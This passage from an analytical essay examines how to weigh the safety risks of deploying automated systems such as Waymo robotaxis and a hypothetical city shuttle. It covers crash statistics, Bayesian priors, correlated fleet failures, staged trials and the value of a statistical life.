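That conclusion still holds for a company starting out, but Waymo has since passed the 270 million mark, with 271.3 million driverless miles. Its cars have been involved in fatal crashes. In January 2025, a speeding SUV hit a line of cars in San Francisco that included an empty Waymo waiting at a red light, according to Understanding AI's *After 50 million miles, Waymos crash a lot less than human drivers*. That September, a motorcyclist in Tempe, Arizona, ran into the back of a turning Waymo, and a second car then struck him. Reyes (2026), in *Has a Waymo Car Ever Caused a Fatal Accident?*, lists a third fatal crash, in Dallas in August 2026, and finds no proof that a Waymo caused any of the three.

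The national death rate, which would require 570 million miles after two deaths, is an unfair benchmark for Waymo. It counts each death once and divides by the miles of all vehicles, whereas a fleet's record includes every fatal crash that involves one of its cars, even though other vehicles are usually involved too. Waymo gives the example of two cars that each drive 100 miles and then collide. Traffic as a whole has had one crash in 200 miles, but each car has had one in 100. Measured per vehicle involved, average human drivers would have had about six fatal crashes over Waymo's distance, or 2.2 per 100 million miles. Against that benchmark, a company with two fatal crashes needs about 285 million miles, which is about 14 million more than Waymo had driven.

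If Waymo's cars were exactly as deadly as human drivers, they would have been expected to have about six fatal crashes, with a 6 percent chance of two or fewer. That is encouraging, but it just misses the usual 5 percent standard, and the benchmark of six is approximate. The headline of a January column by Zipper (2026), *We Still Don’t Know if Robotaxis Are Safer Than Human Drivers*, was therefore defensible on deaths, but it is much harder to defend on injuries.

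### Using injuries to stand in for deaths

Injuries are about 70 times as common as deaths on American roads, so we can learn a good deal about them from a few million miles of driving. Over the 271 million miles, Waymo had about 180 crashes that injured someone, and it estimates that human drivers would have had 841 more. With 180 crashes, the margin of error on Waymo's rate is about 15 percent either way. But two fatal crashes are consistent with a true average anywhere from 0.2 to 7.

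Using injuries as a proxy for deaths requires an assumption about how often an injury crash kills someone. A system with 80 percent fewer injury crashes than human drivers has the same death rate if its injury crashes are five times as likely to be fatal. Waymo's injury crashes are probably less likely to be fatal than human drivers' crashes. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* (2026) examined 78 Waymo crashes, over seven months, that caused an injury or set off an airbag. In 48 of them, another vehicle had hit the Waymo from behind, often while it was stopped. Such crashes are usually less deadly than head-on collisions or crashes into pedestrians.

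Waymo also reports crashes that cause a "serious injury or worse", which are closer to deaths than minor injuries are. This category includes deaths. Otherwise, a system that rarely injured people seriously but often killed them would look safe by this measure.

Simulation is another way to estimate the risk when there are too few deaths to measure it directly. Waymo reconstructed fatal crashes between human drivers in Chandler, Arizona, and simulated its software in place of each driver in turn. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started it, and 82 percent when it replaced the other driver. This is useful evidence about mistakes that people make, but much weaker evidence about mistakes that only the software would make, because the reconstructed crashes contain none.

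### How much worse is close enough?

A company with a small trial may report "no significant difference" between its system and human workers even if the system is twice as dangerous. A non-inferiority test, like the one in the Swedish breast-screening trial, addresses this problem. The new system passes only if the upper end of its range of plausible harm falls below a margin fixed in advance.

In medicine, researchers usually set the margin by clinical judgment. A cost-benefit analyst could instead set it at the break-even extra risk, *s*/*V*. At a VSL of $14.2 million, a saving of $10 an hour offsets seven extra deaths per 10 million hours, so the shuttle could be 176 percent more deadly than its drivers and still break even. If it saved only $1 an hour, the margin would be 18 percent.

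The narrow margin takes far more data to test. If the shuttle is exactly as safe as the drivers, the city needs about 10 million hours of service to have an 80 percent chance of proving that it falls within the wide margin, and about 560 million hours for the narrow one. Where labour is cheap, showing that the extra risk is small enough may cost more than the automation would save.

Margins can also compound. If each new system is allowed to be 20 percent riskier than the last, four replacements could double the risk (1.2^4 = 2.07) even though each passes its test. Measuring each system against the original human standard prevents this.

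### Doubt can raise the expected risk

A city that must decide before the evidence is complete can weight each possible death rate by its probability. Suppose engineers think the shuttle is equally likely to be half as dangerous as human drivers or twice as dangerous. It is tempting to call that parity, since the two possibilities seem to balance. The expected risk is

½ × 0.5 + ½ × 2 = 1.25

times the human risk, which is 25 percent above parity. For the shuttle, that means five expected deaths per 10 million hours, because the system has an even chance of causing two deaths or eight. Doubling the risk adds four deaths, while halving it removes only two. The extra expected death costs $1.42 an hour, so the shuttle passes the cost-benefit test if it saves $10 an hour and fails if it saves $1.

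Wider doubt of the same kind raises the expected risk. If the system is equally likely to have a quarter of the human risk or four times it, the expected risk is 2.1 times the human risk. If the possibilities are a tenth and ten times, it is about five times. When the possibilities are half and double, the safer one must be twice as likely as the other for the expected risk to equal the human risk. But doubt does not always raise the estimate. If the engineers thought the system equally likely to be 50 percent safer or 50 percent more dangerous, the expected risk would equal the human risk.

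### What a prior does to the answer

A prior is the set of probabilities that engineers assign before a trial. It might rest on simulations, the record of similar systems or the quality of the company's testing. A contributor to *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, an email discussion among safety engineers, describes research that changed Kalra and Paddock's question from what miles alone can prove to how much they add to the confidence a developer already had. The contributor calls this more realistic, because nobody would develop a vehicle without taking many precautions first.

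An update multiplies the prior odds by the ratio of how probable the result is under each possibility. If the shuttle's true rate is two deaths per 10 million hours, the chance of no deaths in a one-million-hour trial is 82 percent. If the rate is eight, the chance is 45 percent. The ratio is about 1.8, so after a trial with no deaths, even odds become 1.8 to 1, or a 65 percent chance that the lower rate is the true one. The expected rate falls from 5 to 4.1, still slightly worse than the drivers' 4.

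The table gives expected deaths per 10 million hours for three different priors.

| Prior chance that the system is the safe kind | Before the trial | After 1 million hours, no deaths | After 1 million hours, one death | After 5 million hours, no deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 6.8 | 6.1 | 7.4 | 3.0 |
| 50% | 5.0 | 4.1 | 6.1 | 2.3 |
| 90% | 2.6 | 2.3 | 3.2 | 2.0 |

After a trial of one million hours, whether the system looks safer than human drivers depends on the prior. With the optimistic prior, it looks safer before the trial begins and still does if it kills one person. With the pessimistic prior, it looks more dangerous even if it kills no one. After five million hours without a death, its estimated death rate is below the human rate under all three priors.

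If the seller proposes the 90 percent prior, the city should ask what evidence supports it and which rates it rules out. All three rows assume that the rate is either two or eight. No amount of driving data can bring the calculation to a rate of 30, because the engineers gave that rate a probability of zero at the start.

### When old miles stop counting

The rule of three treats every mile as a test of the same system. Jones (2025), in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, quotes the safety researcher Lorenzo Strigini as saying that the calculation assumes "invariance in a system and the way it is used". But robotaxi companies keep changing their software and moving into new cities and onto freeways.

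Waymo combines the miles from all its software releases. It argues that splitting them would leave too few miles in each group, that recent miles make up most of the total, and that researchers have long pooled different manufacturers' systems to study automatic braking. Pooling is reasonable for estimating what the fleet has done, but it gives weaker evidence about next month's release. Suppose a company drove 15 million miles a month, roughly Waymo's pace in late 2025, and replaced its software every month. If a release had no deaths in its month, the upper bound on its rate would still be 20 fatal crashes per 100 million miles, about nine times the human rate.

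Injuries are more useful here. By Waymo's benchmark, human drivers would have about 57 injury crashes over 15 million miles, and cars with Waymo's record would have about 10. A bad release that tripled the number of injury crashes would show up within a month. An analyst can also count each mile driven under the previous release as a fraction of a mile, perhaps half, though the fraction is a judgment about how much the software changed.

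The human benchmark changes too. It was 1.19 deaths per 100 million miles in 2024, according to NHTSA's *Early Estimate of Motor Vehicle Traffic* (2026), and a robotaxi with that same rate in 2025 would have been 8 percent more deadly than average.

Some errors have no human benchmark. Understanding AI describes a Waymo that took a wrong turn onto a freeway near the Golden Gate Bridge in October 2025 and stopped in the right-hand lane because it was not equipped for freeway driving. More than two minutes later, an SUV swerved around it and hit a pickup truck, which went through a railing and fell more than 15 feet. In another case, a teenager climbed out of a moving Waymo in Arizona, and the car ran over his foot and stayed on it for over eight minutes. A driverless Cruise car made the opposite mistake in San Francisco in 2023, when it pulled over after a collision and dragged a woman about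 20 feet underneath it. A rule requiring cars to stay still after a crash would have prevented the dragging, but it would also have kept the Waymo on the teenager's foot.

Alan Turing and I.J. Good developed a rough way to estimate the chance of another such surprise. The chance that the next incident will be of a new type is about equal to the share of past incidents whose type has occurred only once. If a company has recorded 100 incidents and eight were the only ones of their type, the next incident has about an 8 percent chance of being a new type. The method doesn't estimate how severe a new type of incident would be.

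### When every copy fails at once

Human drivers mostly make their mistakes separately, but copies of an AI system share software, maps and network connections, so one fault can make many copies cause harm at once, which is called correlated failure. In early April 2026, robotaxis from the Chinese company Apollo Go stopped across Wuhan, some of them on freeways, and several crashes seem to have followed. Apollo Go had announced that February that its cars had covered more than 118 million driverless miles, but the Chinese government publishes no crash data, so outsiders can't calculate the company's crash rate.

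Finance has a costlier example. On August 1, 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital installed software that accidentally switched on some old code, and it lost $440 million in 45 minutes. Srivastava and Sah (2026), in *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems*, use the case to illustrate a formula:

expected loss = *P*(failure) × *P*(harm if it fails) × average severity

Better software lowers the chance of failure, while the size of the loss depends on how quickly someone can notice a fault and stop the system. Srivastava and Sah calculate that an off switch and human approval of unusual orders would have cut Knight's expected loss to about $74 million. That figure deserves little weight because it rests on an assumption about how effective the controls would be and on a 98 percent chance of failure, which they obtained by working backwards from the one disaster that happened.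 Separating the chance of failure from the size of the loss is still helpful because it draws attention to cheap precautions that leave the software unchanged, such as installing each update on 5 percent of the buses first.

Correlated failure also undermines the mileage calculation. If one bad update could disable the whole fleet, driving 270 million miles in a single year provides extensive evidence about ordinary driving but only about one year of evidence about the update process. A fleet with a 1 percent chance of such a disaster each year has about a 90 percent chance of going ten years without one.

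### Equal averages and very different worst years

Suppose the city can choose between two automated systems, each providing 10 million hours of service a year. One has only independent crashes, which kill six people in an average year. The other usually matches human drivers, with four deaths a year, but each year it has a 1 percent chance of a fleet-wide fault that kills 200 more people.

| | Independent crashes only | Rare fleet-wide fault |
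|---|---|---|
| Average deaths a year | 6 | 6 |
| Average in a year with no fleet-wide fault | 6 | 4 |
| Deaths in a one-in-a-hundred year | about 13 | about 200 |

Each system is expected to cause two more deaths a year than the drivers, at a cost of $28.4 million, so the standard analysis treats the two systems as equal. After ten years, though, the more erratic system will probably have the better safety record.

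Many people would pay extra to avoid a disaster with two hundred casualties in one morning. Some of their reasons fit easily into a cost-benefit analysis, because an analyst can estimate the costs and add them to the total. The casualties would overwhelm the hospitals, and some people would die who would have survived a crash on an ordinary day. The city would ground the fleet and strand its passengers. The company might go bankrupt and leave families uncompensated. It also has less reason to prevent such a disaster, because it can't lose more than it owns.

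Years of driving can establish that ordinary crashes kill about four people a year, but the 1 percent probability is close to a guess. If the true probability is 3 percent, the average rises from six deaths a year to ten.

The argument against a further premium is that it can lead to more deaths. Suppose the city counts each death in a mass accident as two. The erratic system then counts as eight deaths a year, so the city would prefer a system that kills seven people a year in independent crashes. On average, one more person would die each year to avoid the publicity of a mass accident. That person's family would lose as much as any family in the disaster. Two systems with the same average are also equally dangerous to a passenger who cares only about her own risk.

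This argument is persuasive once the analysis includes a realistic range for the probability and the effects on hospitals and stranded passengers. Adding a multiplier after that gives some deaths more weight because other people died at the same time. Leaving out those effects and also refusing the multiplier would be worse, because the analysis would ignore real harm.

The Stanford economist Charles Jones has used the VSL to estimate what the United States should spend to reduce the risk that AI kills everyone. Gilson (2026) reports that he starts from a value of $10 million a life, which makes avoiding a 1 percent chance of death worth $100,000 a person, more than American output per head. Jones concludes that the country should spend at least 1 percent of GDP, or over $310 billion a year. Across 10 million simulations with different assumptions, the best level of spending averaged slightly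 more than 8 percent of GDP, but in about a third of them it was zero, because the risk was negligible or the spending would not have reduced it. His argument does not need a special premium for catastrophe, since even a small probability of death across a whole population is a huge expected loss. But it applies the VSL to a risk far larger than those workers accept for higher wages, so the $100,000 is a rough indication at best.

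### What agencies do when numbers are missing

Federal agencies often do not quantify the costs or benefits of their rules. The Regulatory Review's *Managing Uncertainty in Benefit-Cost Analysis* (2026) cites a White House report on 30 major rules from fiscal year 2023, excluding those that mainly transfer money. For 11 of them (36.7 percent), agencies did not quantify "either costs or benefits". The article quotes Masur and Posner's warning that these gaps "may be leading to both under- and over-regulation", because nobody can tell whether an unquantified benefit exceeds a known cost. Circular A-4 allows for effects that cannot be measured, but directs agencies to put a money value on the rest where they reasonably can. The article mainly criticizes agencies that identify an economic effect and have evidence about its size, but still give no figure.

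Leaving the safety risk out of the estimate usually favours deploying cheap AI, because the buyer knows the wage and the price of the system exactly, while the extra deaths are uncertain. If an analysis reports a saving of $10 an hour and "possible effects on safety", the reader has no figure for the risk to compare with the saving. In ordinary safety regulation, leaving out effects that are hard to measure works against the rule, because its costs are easier to measure than the lives it saves.

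Reporting a range for the risk is more honest than leaving it blank. After one million hours without a death, the shuttle's true rate could plausibly lie anywhere between almost zero and 30 deaths per 10 million hours. If the shuttle saves $10 an hour, the net result per hour ranges from a gain of nearly $16 to a loss of $27. The ends of the range are not equally likely, so the city also needs a central estimate. With the 50 percent prior, the expected rate is 4.1 deaths per 10 million hours, which gives a net gain of about $9.80 an hour. For rules with effects of $1 billion a year or more, Circular A-4 also asks agencies to describe the probabilities across the range.

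Sensitivity tests can mislead if analysts change only one input at a time. Suppose the shuttle saves $10 an hour and the best estimate is that it causes two extra deaths per 10 million hours. If analysts raise that estimate to six deaths, the expected harm is $8.52 an hour. If they keep two deaths but raise the value of a statistical life (VSL) to $19.9 million, the harm is $3.98 an hour. The shuttle passes both tests because the harm is less than the savings. If analysts make both changes together, the harm rises to $11.94 an hour and the shuttle fails.

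When analysts can't produce even a rough range, Circular A-4 suggests a break-even calculation like the one for extra risk. At a saving of $10 an hour, the shuttle breaks even at 11 deaths per 10 million hours, nearly three times the drivers' rate. By the rule of three, 2.7 million hours without a death would rule out a rate that high. At a saving of $1 an hour, the break-even rate is 4.7, and the city would need 6.4 million hours without a death.

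The same method works on a prior. If the shuttle saves $1 an hour and has completed its one-million-hour trial without a death, buying it has a positive expected value as long as the engineers thought, before the trial, that the chance of it being the safe kind was above about 40 percent. People who can't agree on an exact probability may still agree that it is well above or below 40 percent. If they can't, the break-even figure doesn't settle whether to buy the shuttle, and an analyst who writes that the system "surely" clears the threshold needs to give evidence for that claim.

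## Whether to deploy now or wait

The city can use a break-even figure to decide whether to buy the shuttle system today, but not whether to buy it later or start with a few buses. A system that kills more people than the drivers do this year may kill fewer in five years, possibly because the city's use of it helped improve it.

### The argument for going early

Nidhi Kalra of RAND, a nonprofit research organization, told Congress in February 2017 that when a human driver makes a mistake, usually only that driver learns from it, whereas a developer can use one self-driving car's mistake to correct the whole fleet (Kalra 2017, *Challenges and Approaches to Realizing Autonomous Vehicle Safety*). One could therefore argue for allowing self-driving cars that are less safe than the average driver, if early use makes them safe sooner. She compared the cars to teenagers, who drive badly until they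 have experience and can get it only by driving.

The argument for deploying now has four premises: using the system makes it safer; it would take longer to become as safe without that use; a life saved later counts as much as a life lost now; and no backlash will take the system off the road before the benefits arrive.

Suppose the city runs 10 million hours of service a year, and its human drivers kill four people a year. The automated system would kill six a year for three years, then two a year after its makers learned from those years of service. Deploying it now therefore causes six extra deaths in the first three years. If the makers would have needed eight years to reach the same standard without this experience, deploying now then prevents two deaths a year for five years, or ten in total, which is a net saving of four lives. If they would have needed only five years, it prevents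 four deaths, which is a net loss of two lives.

Discounting shrinks the net saving of four lives to 2.8 at a rate of 3 percent and to 1.5 at 7 percent. A backlash could wipe it out. If the city might abandon the system after three years and go back to drivers, going early saves lives on average only if the chance of that is below 40 percent, or below 22 percent with discounting at 7 percent. (The people who die early are also not the people saved later, which raises a separate question about consent.)

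### Does use make these systems safer?

Kalra cited as evidence of improvement that Google's test cars handed control back to a person once every 600 miles in late 2014 and once every 2,800 miles a year later. She warned that handovers are a poor measure of safety because nobody knows what standard of risk each company applies.

Waymo's later record is better evidence, and it shows little improvement since the early driverless miles. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* summarizes an early study that found 80 percent fewer injury crashes over 7.1 million miles than human drivers would have had. According to Waymo, the reduction was 82 percent at 170 million miles. Waymo (2026) reported the same figure in June at 220 million miles, and it has not changed at 271 million. Only the reduction in crashes with serious injuries has grown,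 from 92 to 95 percent over the last 100 million miles.

These are running totals, so they respond slowly to recent changes. Waymo has also moved into new cities, and a better system might get the same result if the roads there are harder. Many of the remaining crashes are other drivers' mistakes. But the figure that matters most for the learning argument has not visibly changed after 38 times as much driving. Use did reveal particular faults, such as passing stopped school buses, though regulators are still asking whether Waymo has fixed that one.

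Data from the wider industry are too noisy to show whether safety is improving. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) combines data on 23.4 million autonomous miles that companies reported to California from 2020 to 2024. There were 1.67 incidents per million miles. The estimated trend would cut that rate by about 1.4 incidents per million over five years, a large improvement, but the margin of error includes no improvement.

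A system that needs road experience can sometimes get it without putting the public at risk. In 2016 Tesla announced a "shadow" mode in which software makes driving decisions that the car does not carry out, and engineers compare them with what the human driver did. Kalra thought this was promising but unproven. Engineers can't use it to learn how other people would have reacted to the software's driving.

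### The RAND model

The best-known estimate of the harm from waiting comes from Kalra and her RAND colleague David Groves. Their model, described in *RAND Model of Automated Vehicle Safety (MAVS)* (Kalra and Groves 2017), projects annual road deaths with and without automated cars. The user supplies its assumptions about how much driving will grow, how safe ordinary cars will be, how fast people will adopt automated ones, how safe those will be at first, and how quickly they will improve.

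Kalra and Groves ran 500 scenarios. RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017) sets out two of them.

| | Early introduction | Waiting for near perfection |
|---|---|---|
| Cars go on sale | 2020 | 2040 |
| Safety at that point, compared with the average driver | 10% safer | Nearly perfect |
| Cars become about 90% safer | By 2035 | Before going on sale |
| Share of driving reaches 80% | 2060 | 2070 |
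| Lives saved by 2070 | 1.1 million | 580,000 |

In RAND's *The Enemy of Good*, Kalra and Groves compare introducing self-driving cars early with waiting until they are safer. Early introduction saved more lives in the near term in most scenarios, and at least as many in the long term in all of them. Waiting saved nearly as many lives only when the cars improved quickly without widespread use, which Kalra and Groves considered implausible.

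In the RAND scenarios, all the early cars were already 10 percent safer than the average driver. Replacing average drivers with these cars saves lives from the first day, so deploying early increases deaths only if it slows later progress or adds a lot of driving. The study is therefore a strong argument against demanding perfection, but it does not test a shuttle that kills six people where the drivers kill four, which would cause more deaths from the start.

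Learning also contributes less to the result than one might infer from the headline numbers. In the two scenarios above, it accounts for about five years of the 20-year delay. If cars improved just as fast without being deployed, they would be ready in 2035, and the strict policy would still have kept them from buyers for 15 years. Much of the remaining gain from early deployment comes from giving people a head start on replacing their cars, which is a slow process. A city that can switch all its shuttles within a year gains much less from a head start.

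Waymo has since come close to doing what Kalra and Groves thought implausible, by becoming much safer than human drivers before it had many driverless cars on the road. Over its first 7.1 million driverless miles, a distance Americans together drive in less than two minutes, it had about 80 percent fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had. This result covers injuries on city streets, not deaths on all roads, and it followed years of testing with people ready to take the wheel. Other companies may not be able to match it.

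RAND discloses that Kalra's husband was co-founder and president of Nuro, a self-driving start-up, and had worked on Google's cars. It says that neither he nor the companies influenced the work. The result is weak on this question because of the 10 percent assumption, which RAND states openly.

### What has happened after serious failures

Kalra warned that a backlash against even a relatively safe car could halt the whole industry, which might lead to more deaths than anything else. So far, backlashes have hurt companies one at a time.

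In March 2018 an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg, the first bystander killed by a self-driving car, according to *Autonomous Vehicles Do We Really Know The Risks* (2022). Uber sold its self-driving unit in 2020. California suspended Cruise in 2023, after one of its cars dragged a person in San Francisco, and said the company had lied about the crash footage, according to a news headline cited in *Injecting Hallucinations in Autonomous Vehicles* (2025). General Motors stopped funding Cruise's robotaxis in 2024, but Waymo kept expanding throughout these years.

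Then in November 2026 California's motor vehicle department barred Waymo from the state's freeways as an "imminent hazard". *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides* (Campbell, 2026) reports that a driverless Waymo had tried to pass a Highway Patrol car that was slowing traffic. *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026) describes repeated incidents in construction zones. Waymo paused freeway rides nationwide, which it had offered in five of its 13 areas (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*). Waymo's safety comparison leaves out freeways, so its good record doesn't cover the roads that alarmed the state.

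These few cases suggest that a visible failure, or an attempt to hide one, matters more to regulators than the average crash rate, though they can't establish how the public will react next time. A city that deliberately buys a less safe system should expect more such failures. The rest of the industry may survive them, but that won't help the city if its own supplier goes out of business and its lessons are lost.

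### When a trial beats both launching and refusing

The opposing argument is based on the city's uncertainty about the shuttle system. Suppose the city thinks there is an 80 percent chance that the system kills two people per 10 million hours, and a 20 percent chance that it has a hidden fault and kills 20. The drivers kill four in the same number of hours. The system saves $3 an hour, the city runs 10 million hours a year, and it is planning for two years.

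If each death counts as a $14.2 million loss, a good system is worth $58.4 million a year, with $30 million coming from savings and the rest from two fewer deaths. A faulty system loses $197.2 million a year. Weighted by their probabilities, the two outcomes average a gain of $7.3 million a year, so launching looks better than refusing.

But suppose the city can't undo a full launch in the second year, because it has sold the old buses and the drivers have found other work. The launch is then worth about $15 million over the two years. The alternative is to run the system for one million hours in the first year and leave the rest to the drivers. If anyone dies in the trial, the city drops the system, and if nobody does, it expands to full service. A good system has an 82 percent chance of getting through without a death and a faulty one has a 14 percent chance, so in millions of dollars the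 trial is worth

0.1 × 7.3 + 0.8 × 0.82 × 58.4 − 0.2 × 0.14 × 197.2 ≈ 34

This trial does $19 million better than the full launch, even though it leads the city to reject a good system 18 percent of the time and gives up nine-tenths of the first year's saving. That $19 million is the value of information, the most the city should pay for the trial's extra costs, such as separate depots. Compared with keeping the human drivers, the full launch causes 3.2 more expected deaths, while the trial prevents 0.7.

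The size of the saving changes the answer.

| Expected value over two years | Saving of $1 an hour | Saving of $3 | Saving of $10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the drivers | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| One-million-hour trial, then decide | $18 million | $34 million | $98 million |
| Full launch that the city can't undo | –$25 million | $15 million | $155 million |
| Full launch that it can undo after a year | $18 million | $54 million | $180 million |

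When the AI replaces cheap labour and saves only $1 an hour, a year's delay costs little, and the trial is the best option or tied for best. When it saves $10 an hour, the delay costs so much that the city does better to launch immediately, even if the launch can't be reversed and leads to 3.2 more expected deaths.

The last row shows how much the result depends on whether the city can reverse the launch. If it can go back to drivers after a year, a full launch brings in the savings at once and produces ten times as much evidence. It comes out ahead at $3 but saves no lives on net, because the extra deaths expected in the first year cancel those prevented in the second.

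How hard it is to return to human workers depends on the job. A warehouse can find another night watchman within weeks, but a hospital that stops training radiologists would need many years to replace them. A buyer therefore loses least by waiting, and can most easily undo a mistake, in low-skilled, badly paid jobs, provided it keeps the means to do so.

### Two economic models of unknown harm

Economists have studied the same choice for whole economies. Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, imagine an economy in which each sector can use an old technology or a new one that improves faster. The new one may turn out to have disastrous uses. If it does, some of the sectors that adopted it can't switch back. A sector should adopt once

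gain this year > *μ* × *λ* × *η* × *L*

Here *μ* is the current belief that a disaster is coming, *λ* is the chance that it arrives in a given year if it is coming, *η* is the chance that the sector can't switch back, and *L* is the discounted loss from being stuck. As years pass without a disaster, *μ* falls and more sectors adopt.

In their example, *μ* starts at 20 percent, a disaster would take an average of 20 years to occur, half the sectors would be stuck, and the damage would be one to five times a sector's output. After 20 years without a disaster, *μ* falls to about 8 percent. Full adoption takes about 40 years if the new technology grows by 2.6 percent a year, and almost 60 if it grows by 3.8 percent.

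Acemoglu and Lensman argue that a better technology should spread more slowly because the damage grows with the technology's power, while a short delay barely reduces the value of benefits that will keep growing for so long. The effect depends heavily on the discount rate, which they set at 4 percent. At that rate, a permanent loss that starts at $1 a year and grows with the technology is worth $71 today if growth is 2.6 percent and $500 if it is 3.8 percent. Because the result is so sensitive to these rates, the 60-year figure is best read as an illustration.

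The reversal also happens only if the damage exceeds everything the new technology produces. When the damage is smaller, as it probably is for shuttles, gradual adoption is still best in the model, but the best pace is faster when growth is faster.

Their case for delay depends on the assumption that knowledge arrives with time, whether or not anyone uses the technology. Joshua Gans, an economist at the University of Toronto, changes that assumption in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (2024). His model has two periods, and society can discover harm only by using the technology. If the technology is harmful and society adopts it for a share *x* of its possible uses, the chance of finding out in the first period is also *x*.

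Let each unit of use bring a benefit *b*, and a harm *d* if the technology is harmful. Let *μ* be the chance that it is, and *δ* the weight on the second period. If society can undo adoption, using the technology everywhere at once is worth

*b* − *μd* + *δ*(1 − *μ*)*b*

The last term is the benefit of continuing if no harm appears. The total is positive when *μ* is below (1 + *δ*)*b* / (*d* + *δb*). (Gans's January 2024 draft prints a minus sign in the denominator, but his payoffs give a plus.) With *b* = 1, *d* = 4 and *δ* = 0.9, the limit on *μ* is 39 percent, compared with 25 percent if society learned nothing from deployment. When *μ* is between those two limits, society should accept an expected loss in the first period to find out whether the technology is harmful.

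Irreversibility makes the first step smaller. The table applies Gans's payoffs to the same numbers.

| Chance that the technology is harmful | Best first-period adoption if society can undo it | If it can't |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 100% | 100% |
| 20% | 100% | 69% |
| 27% | 100% | 45% |
| 30% | 100% | None |
| 40% | None | None |

At 27 percent, the technology fails an ordinary expected-value test, yet it is still worth adopting in part because of what society would learn.

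A first step of 45 percent is hardly a trial, and it is that large because Gans ties the chance of discovery directly to the share of use. In the shuttle example, a tenth of the service was enough to expose most serious faults. The right size for a first step depends on how quickly a harm shows up, and rare harms need far more use than common ones. In *The Right Way to Regulate AI*, Gans (2024) recommends small-scale experiments that can reveal harms early enough to limit the damage.

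The history of airbags supports Gans's account of how people discover harm. American regulators predicted in 1977 that airbags would save about 9,000 lives a year, but Kalra reports that they later saved 2,000 to 3,000 a year. Early airbags inflated hard enough to protect an adult man without a seat belt, and between 1990 and 2008 airbags killed 291 people, many of them children or small women. Only widespread use made the danger clear, and manufacturers then improved the design.

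Both assumptions can hold at once, depending on who is deciding. Society as a whole can learn how the shuttles fail only if someone runs them, but a single city can wait and learn from other cities. Every city therefore has a reason to wait, and if they all do, none of them will learn this. That is a good argument for national governments to help pay for early trials and to make companies publish the results.

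### Deploying in stages

Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026), in *Technology Speed Limits*, allow for learning through both time and use. They consider a regulator overseeing a company that may know more than the regulator and care less about the harm. They propose an "adaptive speed limit", a cap on how much the technology can grow in each period, which the regulator resets as evidence arrives. The company can choose its own pace below the cap. If it goes more slowly, perhaps because it has privately seen something worrying, society is no worse off. They prove that no other policy gives a better worst-case result across whatever the company might know or want. The proof assumes that growth is irreversible and that the regulator can work out where to set the cap, which is the hard part in practice.

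In 2017, American manufacturers could sell 2,500 cars a year under an exemption from the usual vehicle safety standards, and policymakers were considering raising the limit to 100,000. That May, *Challenges and Approaches to Realizing Autonomous Vehicle Safety and Mobility Benefits* (Kalra, 2017) proposed starting with a small number and raising the cap after the cars had proved safe on the road. Drug approval works similarly, with each phase exposing more people and requiring stronger evidence.

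A cap limits the damage from the worst plausible case. In the two-year example, a faulty system would kill two people on average during the one-million-hour trial and 20 during a year of full service.

Before the trial, the city should also write down a rule for when to expand and when to stop, because after a death the company will have reasons to call it a freak event, and frightened officials may overreact. In the example, each million hours without a death raises the odds that the system is good sixfold, and each death divides them by ten, so it takes about 1.3 million hours without a death to offset one death. With a saving of $3 an hour, the city should expand after one million hours only if nobody has died, after two million only if at most one person has, and after five million only if at most three have.

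Deaths are too rare to be the only trigger for suspending a service. A sensible rule would also count injuries and dangerous behaviour, such as passing a stopped school bus, and would suspend only the part of the service where the problems occur. California's order, for example, stopped Waymo's service on freeways but let it continue on city streets.

More evidence stops being useful when no plausible result would change the decision. After five million hours without a death, the city would reject the system only if four deaths happened at once, so there is little point in holding the service at half size for another year. A trial can also be useless from the start. If the system saved more than $22.72 an hour, even the faulty version, with its 16 extra deaths a year, would pass the basic rule. Anyone who still wanted the trial must think that $14.2 million is too low a value for each death,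 or that the rule leaves something out.

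## Whether extra risk should be priced above the standard value

The standard value of $14.2 million per death may be too low for the extra deaths that a cheaper, less safe machine causes. People would lose safety they already have, and they may want more money to give it up than they would have paid to gain it. They may also mind a death more if the victim never chose the risk, if they dread that way of dying, or if the machine was supposed to keep people safe.

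### The price of giving up safety

The shuttle passenger would pay 20 cents an hour for the safer ride but would want 60 cents to give it up, so their willingness to accept is three times their willingness to pay. In *Is there a kink in consumers' threshold value for cost‐effectiveness*, O'Brien, Gertsen and colleagues (2002) collected studies that measured both amounts for the same benefit. Willingness to accept was higher in every study, though by very different amounts.

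| Type of study | Number of studies | Willingness to accept divided by willingness to pay |
|---|---|---|
| Environment | 7 | 3.2 to 89.4 |
| Health care | 2 | 1.9 to 6.4 |
| Safety | 4 | 1.1 to 3.6 |
| Experiments | 7 | 1.3 to 2.6 |

Tunçel and Hammitt (2014), in *A new meta-analysis on the WTP/WTA disparity*, found that the amount people would accept to give something up averaged about 3.3 times what they would pay to get it for all goods, and 5.1 times for health and safety together. The gap was smaller for ordinary purchases than for things people rarely buy, and the use of hypothetical questions did not fully explain it. Across 13 studies of health care alone, though, people valued losses only about 1.6 to 1.9 times as highly as equal gains.

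At the standard value of a statistical life, a driving system that saves $1 a mile can cause about seven extra deaths per 100 million miles before its costs exceed its benefits. If each extra death counts at three times that value, or $42.6 million, the limit falls to 2.3 deaths.

| Ratio | Extra deaths per 100 million miles at break-even, counting deaths only | If injuries and damage rise in step |
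|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.0 | 2.0 |
| 2 | 3.5 | 1.0 |
| 3 | 2.3 | 0.7 |
| 5 | 1.4 | 0.4 |

The high ratio for small risks is hard to explain. Income limits what a person can pay to avoid a risk but not what she can demand for accepting one, and that limit hardly matters for a one-in-a-million risk worth $14.20. Economists draw a curve through all the combinations of money and risk that she likes equally well. The VSL is the slope of that curve at her current position. If the curve is smooth, its slope is almost the same a short distance in either direction, so she should demand about as much to accept a small risk as she would pay to avoid it.

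A threefold gap therefore needs another cause. It might be loss aversion, the tendency to feel a loss more strongly than an equal gain, which would put a kink in the curve at her present position. Or people may be unable to answer the questions reliably. The philosopher Jonathan Wolff, in *What is the value of preventing a fatality?*, doubts that most people could put a dependable price on a 1 in 100,000 chance of death.

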